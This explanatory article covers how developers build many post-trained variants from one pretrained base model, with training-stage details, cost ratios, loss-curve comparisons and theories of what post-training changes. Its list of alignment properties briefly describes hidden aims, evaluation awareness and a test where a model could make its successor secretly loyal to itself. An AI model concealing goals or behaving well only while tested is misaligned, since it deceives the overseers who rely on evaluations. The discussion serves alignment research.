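# Many Post-Training Variants from a Single Pretrained Base Model: What They Can and Cannot Correct

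## From one pretrained model to many finished ones

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which change step by step during training. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest phase of training, teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large corpus. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no fixed role as an assistant. Post-training, the second phase, shapes how the model responds through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Developers keep a copy of the base model, so they can post-train it again with other data or for another purpose. Each finished model they make this way, or by giving a model different standing instructions,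 is a variant.

Pretraining takes most of the computing budget, and developers can repeat it only rarely. If they can correct a fault in a model's behavior by training an existing base further, each pretraining run gives them many attempts. They train a variant, test it, and go back to the same base if it falls short. They get few attempts at a fault that comes from pretraining, because every variant may inherit it and fixing it may require another long run. Anyone who hopes to solve alignment problems (mismatches between what a model does and what its developers intend) by trial and error therefore needs to know which faults they can correct without repeating pretraining. Researchers disagree about how many real attempts the variants provide.

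### The stages of training

Few developers publish every step from raw text to product. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which releases its models openly, did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and method of each stage. Commercial developers disclose far less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, has a short section on training data and process. It lists broad kinds of data and describes the company's web crawler, but gives no amounts and only one sentence on the "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" that followed pretraining. The table traces the larger Olmo model's training through to its "Think" variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

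| Stage | What goes in | Training signal | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | The next token in the text | Yes |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected and machine-written text, much of it mathematics, code and question answering | The next token in the text | Yes |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens of long documents mixed with midtraining data | The next token in the text | Yes |
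| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.25 million prompts with example responses | The next token of the example response | Yes |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse | The contrast within each pair | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | An automatic score for the model's own responses | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before each conversation | None | No |

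In pretraining, the algorithm compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the weights so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. The average error over N tokens is the pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A model needs a good deal of knowledge to continue a text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and starts on a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs a procedure for multiplication. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. The paper uses the word *persona* for a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way.

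Developers' choices during pretraining already affect what the model becomes. Ai2, for example, gave extra weight to science and software pages and repeated the highest-quality web text up to seven times.

Midtraining uses the same training signal as pretraining but changes the mix of text. On Ai2's mathematics tests for base models, the 32-billion-weight model rose from 48.4 to 69.7 during this stage, which used less than 2 percent as much text per run as pretraining. The score then fell to 61.4 after the long-context extension, which lets the model handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Roughly 6 percent of the midtraining mix was instruction data and another 8 percent was written-out reasoning, which Ai2 included to prepare the model for post-training. So a modern base model has read a great many examples of an assistant at work before anyone trains it to be one.

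Supervised fine-tuning works much like pretraining, since the model still learns to predict tokens. The model now trains on conversations in which an assistant responds as the developers want, and it learns to imitate those responses. Ai2 took most of its prompts from public collections and had other models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write many of the responses. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million examples concern safety, including attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, and 290 concern Olmo's identity.

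Preference training uses judgments of which response is better. Some developers pay people to make these judgments, as Anthropic does with crowd workers. For the Think variant, Ai2 instead assumed that a large model's response is better than a small model's. Ai2 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using the model's starting state as a reference point. The contrast between the two responses mattered more than the quality of the better one. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight development model on only the better responses, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they trained it on the same responses paired with worse ones, the score rose to 72.9.

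In reinforcement learning nobody supplies a response to copy. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a program called a verifier scores each one. For mathematics the verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer; for code it runs tests; for precise instructions it checks each constraint. General chat has no such check, so Ai2 used another language model as the judge. The training signal for response i is its advantage over the group:

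advantage of i = reward of i − average reward of the group

Suppose two of eight responses to a problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so Ai2 discards such groups.

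A system prompt changes only the text that the finished model reads. Even without post-training, prompting can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe how developers can do this by presenting the user's request as part of a dialogue with a helpful assistant, sometimes after several sample conversations. The model is still predicting text, but the most likely continuation is now a useful reply.

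### One base, several variants

Developers can take one base model through these stages in different ways. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built both a Think and an Instruct variant from the same 32-billion-weight base, according to its model card *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*. Instruct gives short, direct answers and can call outside tools. Ai2 started Instruct's fine-tuning from the Think variant as it stood after its own fine-tuning, because doing so had produced an average gain of 3.3 points in a trial with the smaller model. For another set of variants, RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-weight base. It also resumed the Think variant's reinforcement learning after release and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Ai2 had to pretrain each base model only once, and the larger base took about 47 of the 56 days in the original training schedule.

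Commercial developers also make multiple versions from one pretrained model. Anthropic saves snapshots during training and keeps a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Two products can also share all their weights. According to Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model in two configurations, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two get similar test scores where those safeguards do not trigger.

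The replies in the next table are invented for illustration. In every row, the user writes, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?"

| Model and instructions | Reply |
|---|---|
| Base model, given only the request | "I moved out in March and left the place spotless. Has anyone else dealt with this? Any advice welcome." |
| Fine-tuned model, no system prompt | "Write to your landlord and ask for an itemized list of deductions. Gather your lease and photos. If that fails, you may be able to go to small claims court. Where do you live? The rules vary." |
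| Same fine-tuned model; a tenants' charity tells it to be brief and offer to draft letters | "You may well be able to get it back. Shall I draft a letter? I need the amount and the date you moved out." |
| Same fine-tuned model; a rental agency tells it to discuss only viewings and repairs | "I can only help with viewings and repairs here. For deposit questions, please contact the office or a tenants' advice service." |

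The base model continued the request as if it were the opening of a forum post. The other three replies all come from the same set of weights. The rental agency's version has the same information about deposits as the charity's, but avoids the subject because of its instructions.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do under favorable conditions, such as a well-chosen prompt, several tries or a little further training. A disposition is what it tends to do in a given situation. Evaluators test a capability by looking for the best performance they can get from the model, and they measure a disposition by counting how often a behavior occurs. The misalignment rate, for instance, is the share of test cases in which a model takes an action its developers would call misaligned. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it refers to a model's "capabilities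 and propensities", and it uses the helpful-only version in some of its analyses of dangerous capabilities, where refusals could hide what the model can do.

The Olmo scores do not fit a neat division in which pretraining supplies the capabilities and post-training the dispositions. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the larger Instruct variant's score rose from 8.2 to 57.9 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, but only from 23.7 to 25.0 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Much of the mathematical skill was probably there throughout, because the Think model from which Instruct's fine-tuning started had already scored 66.2 on AIME. Fine-tuning on short answers lowered that to 8.2, and the later stages recovered most of it, probably by changing whether the model wrote out enough working to use its skill. A low benchmark score can therefore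 mean either that a model lacks a skill or that it does not write out enough working to use it.

The fine-tuning step that lowered Instruct's mathematics score also raised its safety score from 64.8 to 92.1. Training can also change dispositions it doesn't target. When Ai2 extended reinforcement learning for the Think variant, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the prompts for that stage covered only instruction following, mathematics, code and general chat.

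Pretraining loss shows more clearly what the first phase contributes because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it measures the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used it to compare models with similar bases. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports from Kaplan's post that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Although equal loss does not prove that the two models share a base, it does mean that better text prediction cannot explain the gap, and that later training can add a great deal to what users see a model do.

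### The properties in question

"Alignment" also covers several different things, and a method that corrects one may leave another untouched. Seven are worth keeping apart.

- Tone and refusals: how a model addresses people, which requests it turns down, and how often it turns down harmless ones by mistake.
- Honesty, which includes admitting ignorance and correcting a false premise in a question. It overlaps with capability, since a model that lacks a fact may invent one.
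- Conduct in unfamiliar agent tasks. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files or sending messages. Developers cannot rehearse every such task in training. Anthropic tests for destructive or reckless actions that a model takes in pursuit of a goal the user has set.
- Expectations about how AIs behave. A base model has read fiction, news and research about AI, and when a text casts it as an AI assistant it predicts what such an assistant would do. The behavior it expects before any post-training is its pretraining prior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, who use the term "alignment prior", probe it with two-way choices. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values.
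- Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer system. This one is a capability, and a refusal hides it without removing it.
- Hidden aims: goals that a model pursues and conceals. They are hard to test for, because a model that recognizes a test (researchers call this evaluation awareness) can behave well until it ends. A confession proves little either. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model filled in the making of paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They think it likely that the model was borrowing a familiar character from its pretraining data.
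- Stability under later training: whether the other properties survive when the developer, or a customer who can fine-tune the model, trains it further. Olmo's safety score moved 27 points in one extra round of fine-tuning. It happened to move upward, but a test result describes the checkpoint that the evaluators had in front of them, and the next round may change it.

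## What a post-training variant costs compared with a new pretrained model

How many variants a developer can try depends mainly on two prices. Call P the cost of pretraining one base model, and R the cost of taking that base through one full round of post-training. A developer who pretrains k bases and makes n variants from them spends

total = k × P + n × R

and P/R is the number of variants that cost as much as one more base. Few developers publish either price, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. They come in dollars, in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) or in compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes.

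### From a hundred variants to ten

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. Its example is a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. At those prices, a developer that put off its next pretraining run could pay for 100 more rounds of post-training.

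That changed around September 2024, when developers learned to scale up the reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length before they answer. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could now get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In the illustration, pretraining would then cost $20 million and post-training $2 million, so P/R falls to 10.

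However, R stays at $2 million throughout. The ratio fell because the base became cheaper, so the developer can afford more attempts at both pretraining and post-training. In the old case, $202 million buys one base and one variant. In the new case, it buys one base and 91 variants, or nine bases with one variant each and $4 million left over.

Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and in a footnote it estimates that GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million. The saving applies to benchmark performance, and two models with equal scores can still have different dispositions.

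### A base with a published bill

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published GPU-hours for two products it made from one base. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report (2024) lists 2,664,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At the report's rate of $2 an hour, the base cost about $5.6 million and the post-training cost $10,000.

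DeepSeek then used the same base for R1, a reasoning model. It reported in *Nature* in 2025 that R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours. Training a forerunner, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on the base took 101,000 of these, preparing fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000.

| Variant of the DeepSeek-V3 base | GPU-hours for the base | GPU-hours for post-training | Rounds for the price of the base |
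|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,783,000 | 5,000 | About 557 |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 2,783,000 | 147,000 | About 19 |

The choice of post-training recipe alone changed the ratio of post-training cost to pretraining cost by a factor of almost 30. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it reported a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. At that ratio, the cost of pretraining one base model would pay for fewer than ten rounds of post-training.

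The ratio is different again in calendar time. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days of a 56-day schedule, which left nine days for post-training. About five rounds of post-training at that length would take as long as training one new base model, even if they used far fewer chips.

### Reinforcement learning raises the price

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training material, often at great length, and developers discard some of it. Chips also do this work less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the middle of each range, an operation costs about twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. If a round of reinforcement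 learning takes 10 percent as many operations as pretraining, it would therefore cost about 20 percent as much, and a budget equal to the cost of pretraining would cover five rounds per base instead of ten.

The amount of compute used in post-training has also grown. OpenAI reported at the release of its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 that it had increased training compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer who started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would reach 10 percent after four months and 100 percent after eight. From then on, tripling post-training compute would roughly double total training compute, and Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much longer than a year.

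Developers differ in how much compute they use for post-training relative to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that post-training for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, used about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining. They put Google's share for Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5 percent at launch, and believe that Google used more for Gemini 3. A share of 5 percent or less would allow 20 or more rounds of post-training for the compute of one pretraining run. By contrast, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, stated in its February 2026 announcement of the model Composer 1.5 that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model as before, and that post-training had used more compute than the base's pretraining. P/R is then below 1, so repeating all of Composer's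 post-training would take more compute than pretraining its base again.

A developer who wants to correct one fault may not need to repeat all of post-training. Starting from a partly post-trained model, as Ai2 did with Olmo's Instruct variant, means paying only for the added steps. Training on a few thousand example conversations can be cheap even when the starting model was expensive to make. But the new variant inherits whatever the earlier post-training put into the model, as well as everything from pretraining. If the reinforcement learning caused the fault, the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and pay to repeat that stage.

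### What the loss curves show about variants

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data that show how much variants have contributed to progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits to AI progress. Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the slopes can be compared between companies but the levels cannot.

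Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to the fourth. If that probability was 0.40, the loss for this token is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Raising e to minus the average loss gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token.

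The Japanese news site behind oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collected the following figures from Kaplan's post. The third column is calculated from the second.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the right token | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
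| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to the next two | | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's base model predicts text better than o3's, yet GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, so it gained less from better pretraining than o3 did from better post-training.

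A capability score has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI, which publishes a similar index, says its scale is arbitrary but linear, so a ten-point gap should mean as much at 100 as at 140. When that index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in tests by the evaluation group METR. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, close to Anthropic's figures, so this rough conversion may also apply to Anthropic's index. The ten points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet would then correspond to about two doublings.

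Two companies' models are a small sample, and the companies chose what to publish. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same pattern in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss and fitted a line that predicts the finished model's score from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) came from something other than better text prediction, most of it probably post-training. Most of these models do not share a base, so the result reflects improvement in the field's methods and does not show how much a developer can get out of any single base.

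### Which released models share a base

Kourabi and Patel make the strongest claim about reuse. In January 2026, ten months before OpenAI released its loss figures, they wrote that OpenAI had used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series, and that post-training had driven all of OpenAI's gains for 18 months. If they are right, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 and its 5.1 and 5.2 updates, at least six releases, all came from one pretraining run.

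OpenAI's curve fits that account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The three Claude Sonnets may also share a base model, for the same reason.

But equal loss does not prove that two models share a base. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, which is within 0.01 of GPT-4o's. Yet the two models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A base model learns its weights for one particular set of tokens, so GPT-4o very probably had its own pretraining run. A writer on the blog of AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that OpenAI made GPT-4o by distilling GPT-4, that is, by training a smaller model to imitate it.

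As Mowshowitz points out, the change of tokenizer also makes the figures harder to interpret. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 900. If the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might cut it into 950 tokens, and the same total error would then give a loss of 0.95. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the published figures may understate how much better GPT-4o's base is than GPT-4's. Ivanov's study avoids the problem by adjusting every loss for the tokenizer.

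GPT-4o and o3 are easier to compare if they use the same tokenizer, but a small difference of 0.002 remains. It could come from rounding, a second pretraining run with a similar result, or extra midtraining on the same base. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training programs back into midtraining, so the company may have kept one pretrained model and revised it between products. Sharing a base this way would still spare OpenAI the cost of a new pretraining run, and would let it change what the model had been trained on before post-training began.

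The evidence makes it likely that OpenAI got several generations of products from one long pretraining run, and plausible that Anthropic did the same on a smaller scale. Reuse of a base model is certain only where the developer has named the base, as DeepSeek and Ai2 have.

### Bases now change more often

Long reuse of one base may have been specific to 2024 and 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Post-training cannot cause such a fall, so OpenAI must have been making better bases. Mowshowitz's reading is that these began with GPT-5.3.

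The shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Newer models may also train on more code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov's results are evidence against this, at least for open models, because they hardly changed when the test used web pages instead.

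Anthropic's base models seem to be changing quickly too. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) identifies three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026, the last with a much lower loss. When base models are replaced this quickly, developers have less time to find and correct each one's faults, and they have to check whether a correction that worked on the old base also works on the new one.

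New bases are affordable partly because a single training run costs less than many people assumed. 机器之心 also relays a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Denain and Wu convert operations into money like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak reached × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

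By their figure, an H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At a quarter of that speed and $2.25 an hour, 10^26 operations would take about 112 million GPU-hours and cost about $250 million. Anthropic uses other chips and pays other prices, so this is only a rough ceiling for those models. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is well below that ceiling (message reproduced in Willison, 2025).

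### What the final run leaves out

All of these prices cover only the final run, which produces the released model, and most spending goes to other work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that final runs took 9.6 percent of it. The rest went to experiments, machine-written training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Excluding its video models lowers the share to about 12 percent, which Denain and Wu consider too low.

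These shares count pretraining and post-training together, and nobody outside the companies knows how the experiments divide between the two. If each final run needs about nine times its own cost in other work, as OpenAI's 2024 figures would suggest, P and R both rise tenfold and their ratio does not change. Epoch AI gives a reason to think that post-training has needed more than its share of experiments. The new reinforcement learning methods were immature and took a lot of testing, and each test takes longer on a larger model because it works through practice tasks more slowly. Epoch AI believes this is why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller base instead of applying the new methods to GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was already finished.

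Practice tasks are a separate cost. Developers call them environments. Each is a simulated workplace with a task and a way of scoring the result. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a commercial website for agents to practice on costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, three times the post-training run in Epoch AI's illustration. Coding tasks come from public software projects. A task is usable only if at least one test fails before the known fix and passes after it, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. Most candidates fail these checks. One public collection began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for V3.2. For law, medicine or finance, developers hire professionals to write the tasks and the scoring rules, usually for at least three months.

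Developers can reuse an environment for later models, so it weighs on the first variant and hardly at all on the fiftieth. Testing is different, because a result for one variant may not hold for the next. With F for data and environments, and T for testing one variant, the sum becomes

total = k × P + F + n × (R + T)

T can be large. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports 5,000 hours of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model do harm) for the reasoning version of GPT-5, with partners that included the US and British government institutes for AI testing. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is two and a half years of one person's work. Testing a hundred variants that thoroughly would take 250 years of one person's work, so a developer would probably screen most of them with automatic tests and keep the human testers for a few candidates. Trying to fix a fault that only skilled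 people can find therefore costs much more than R, and buying more chips does little to lower the cost.

Even a variant that needs no retraining has to go through some testing. GPT-5 came with four preset personalities that users could switch between in the settings, and OpenAI tested all four internally for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

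## Theories of what post-training can and cannot change

Even a developer who can afford dozens of variants needs to know what further post-training can change in a given base model. Researchers have proposed four accounts of this: reweighting, the superficial alignment hypothesis, elasticity and the persona selection model. They developed these accounts for different purposes and tested them mostly on mathematics, translation, refusals and style. They have studied hidden aims and behavior in unfamiliar agent tasks much less.

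### Reweighting

If reinforcement learning did nothing but maximize reward, the model would end up giving its single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and cite translation, summarization and dialogue models that lost fluency and variety in this way. Developers often prevent it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

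objective = average reward − β × D(new, base)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ base probability) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows when the new model often gives responses that the base rarely gives. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. "Base" here means the model the stage starts from, often a checkpoint that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

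The objective has an exact solution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it by setting the slope of the objective to zero for each response, which gives log(new ÷ base) = reward ÷ β plus a constant. Taking exponentials, for any response to a given prompt,

new probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the base as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

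Suppose the base model gives a certain response with probability 0.001, and that this response earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. At β = 0.2, the response has a weight of 0.001 × exp(5), or about 0.148, against 0.999 for everything else, so its probability rises to about 13 percent. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.001 × exp(10), or about 22, and its probability rises to about 96 percent. If the base probability were one in a billion, the response would reach only 0.002 percent at β = 0.1, but 33 percent at β = 0.05.

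In the formula, a developer can make almost any response common by weakening the penalty. Only responses with a probability of exactly zero cannot become more likely, and language models rarely assign exactly zero. In practice, sampling limits what training can change, because reinforcement learning scores only the responses the model writes. With eight responses per prompt, a response with a probability of 0.001 appears in about one group in 125, and a one-in-a-billion response appears in about one group in 125 million. The other groups provide no training signal because every response in them earns zero.

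The same limit applies to faults. If a model does something harmful once in a million responses, a training run that samples a few hundred thousand responses will probably never penalize it. Over a hundred million responses after release, it would happen about a hundred times.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the sampling limit by changing how likely one behavior was at the start. A response earned the reward only if it contained the exact words of a movie quotation about a box of chocolates. The researchers first fine-tuned some copies of a model to make the quotation common and others to suppress it almost to zero. The first group learned quickly, while the suppressed copies never produced the quotation and so learned nothing. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5 percent and made no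 progress for 40 steps before succeeding, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and failed. Since 0.5 percent is far from zero, Qwen3-1.7B might have succeeded with more samples per step.

Partial credit avoids this problem. When Clay and colleagues rewarded responses according to how few insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn them into the quotation, models could learn it even if their initial probability of producing it was negligible. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the base gives the correct response with probability α, the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly as 1/α. Where the base does no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response, but a reward after each step removes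 the exponential growth. Similarly, a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10^20 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, it can be opened in at most 200 tries.

A grader can easily give partial credit for a quotation. Giving partial credit for honesty about a hidden aim is much harder, because the grader would need to know the aim to tell which of two denials was closer to the truth. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the sampling problem differently, because a person or another model writes the response instead of the base model.

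#### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether large-scale reinforcement learning stays within what the base model could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5 percent of the time, while the trained model solves one 90 percent of the time and the other never. Training has then raised average pass@1 from 5 to 45 percent but lowered average pass@100 from over 99 percent to 50 percent.

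*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern and concluded that the reasoning of the trained models "remain[s] bounded" by their bases. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), the pattern held for six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the base overtook the trained model somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. Making the trained model's output as random as the base's narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the trained models had probably lost some solutions, not just become more repetitive.

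Later experiments complicate this finding. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, did better in two attempts than its base did in sixteen. But in the earlier work, bases needed more than sixteen attempts to overtake trained models, so this base might still have caught up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains even at 256 attempts, for models built on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek bases. Its method first has a teacher guide the model on problems at or beyond its limit, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned. That fits the reweighting account, because the teacher supplies responses that the base would hardly ever have sampled.

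The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying it directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised success on school mathematics with both one attempt and 32. Applied after supervised fine-tuning, it mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues from such evidence that there is no single answer to whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In one experiment it cites, the base model had the separate skills for a task but had never been trained on them in combination, and reinforcement learning taught it combinations that transferred to other tasks.

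The formula applies to one prompt at a time, which is the larger gap in the account for alignment. It gives the best new probabilities for a prompt that has a reward, but no prediction for prompts that training never covered, and most of the worry about agents concerns those uncovered prompts. Fan also notes that practical algorithms only approximate the exact solution.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

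In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples and got an assistant that followed instructions well. They concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial", and that scores on many tasks keep rising well past 1,000 examples.

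Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a length. The complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, is

complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches the target score, given the model's weights

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis then becomes that a base model reduces the shortest program for many tasks from very long to very short. No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers searched with all three methods and reported the shortest programs they found. The true lengths may be smaller.

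| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | English to French translation | 0.5 kilobytes | 34.4, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | School mathematics | 0.5 kilobytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | School mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | School mathematics | 0.6 megabytes | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3, 7B | Following precise instructions | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5%, its best |
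| SmolLM3, 3B | School mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4%, its best |

Half a kilobyte is about a paragraph of plain text. With that much information, the 32-billion-weight model reached 72 percent in mathematics, and 300 times as much added only six points. The gigabyte figure is about the size of a complete new set of weights for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, typically stored at two bytes each. A base model can therefore be capable of a good score and still need a great deal of information to reach it.

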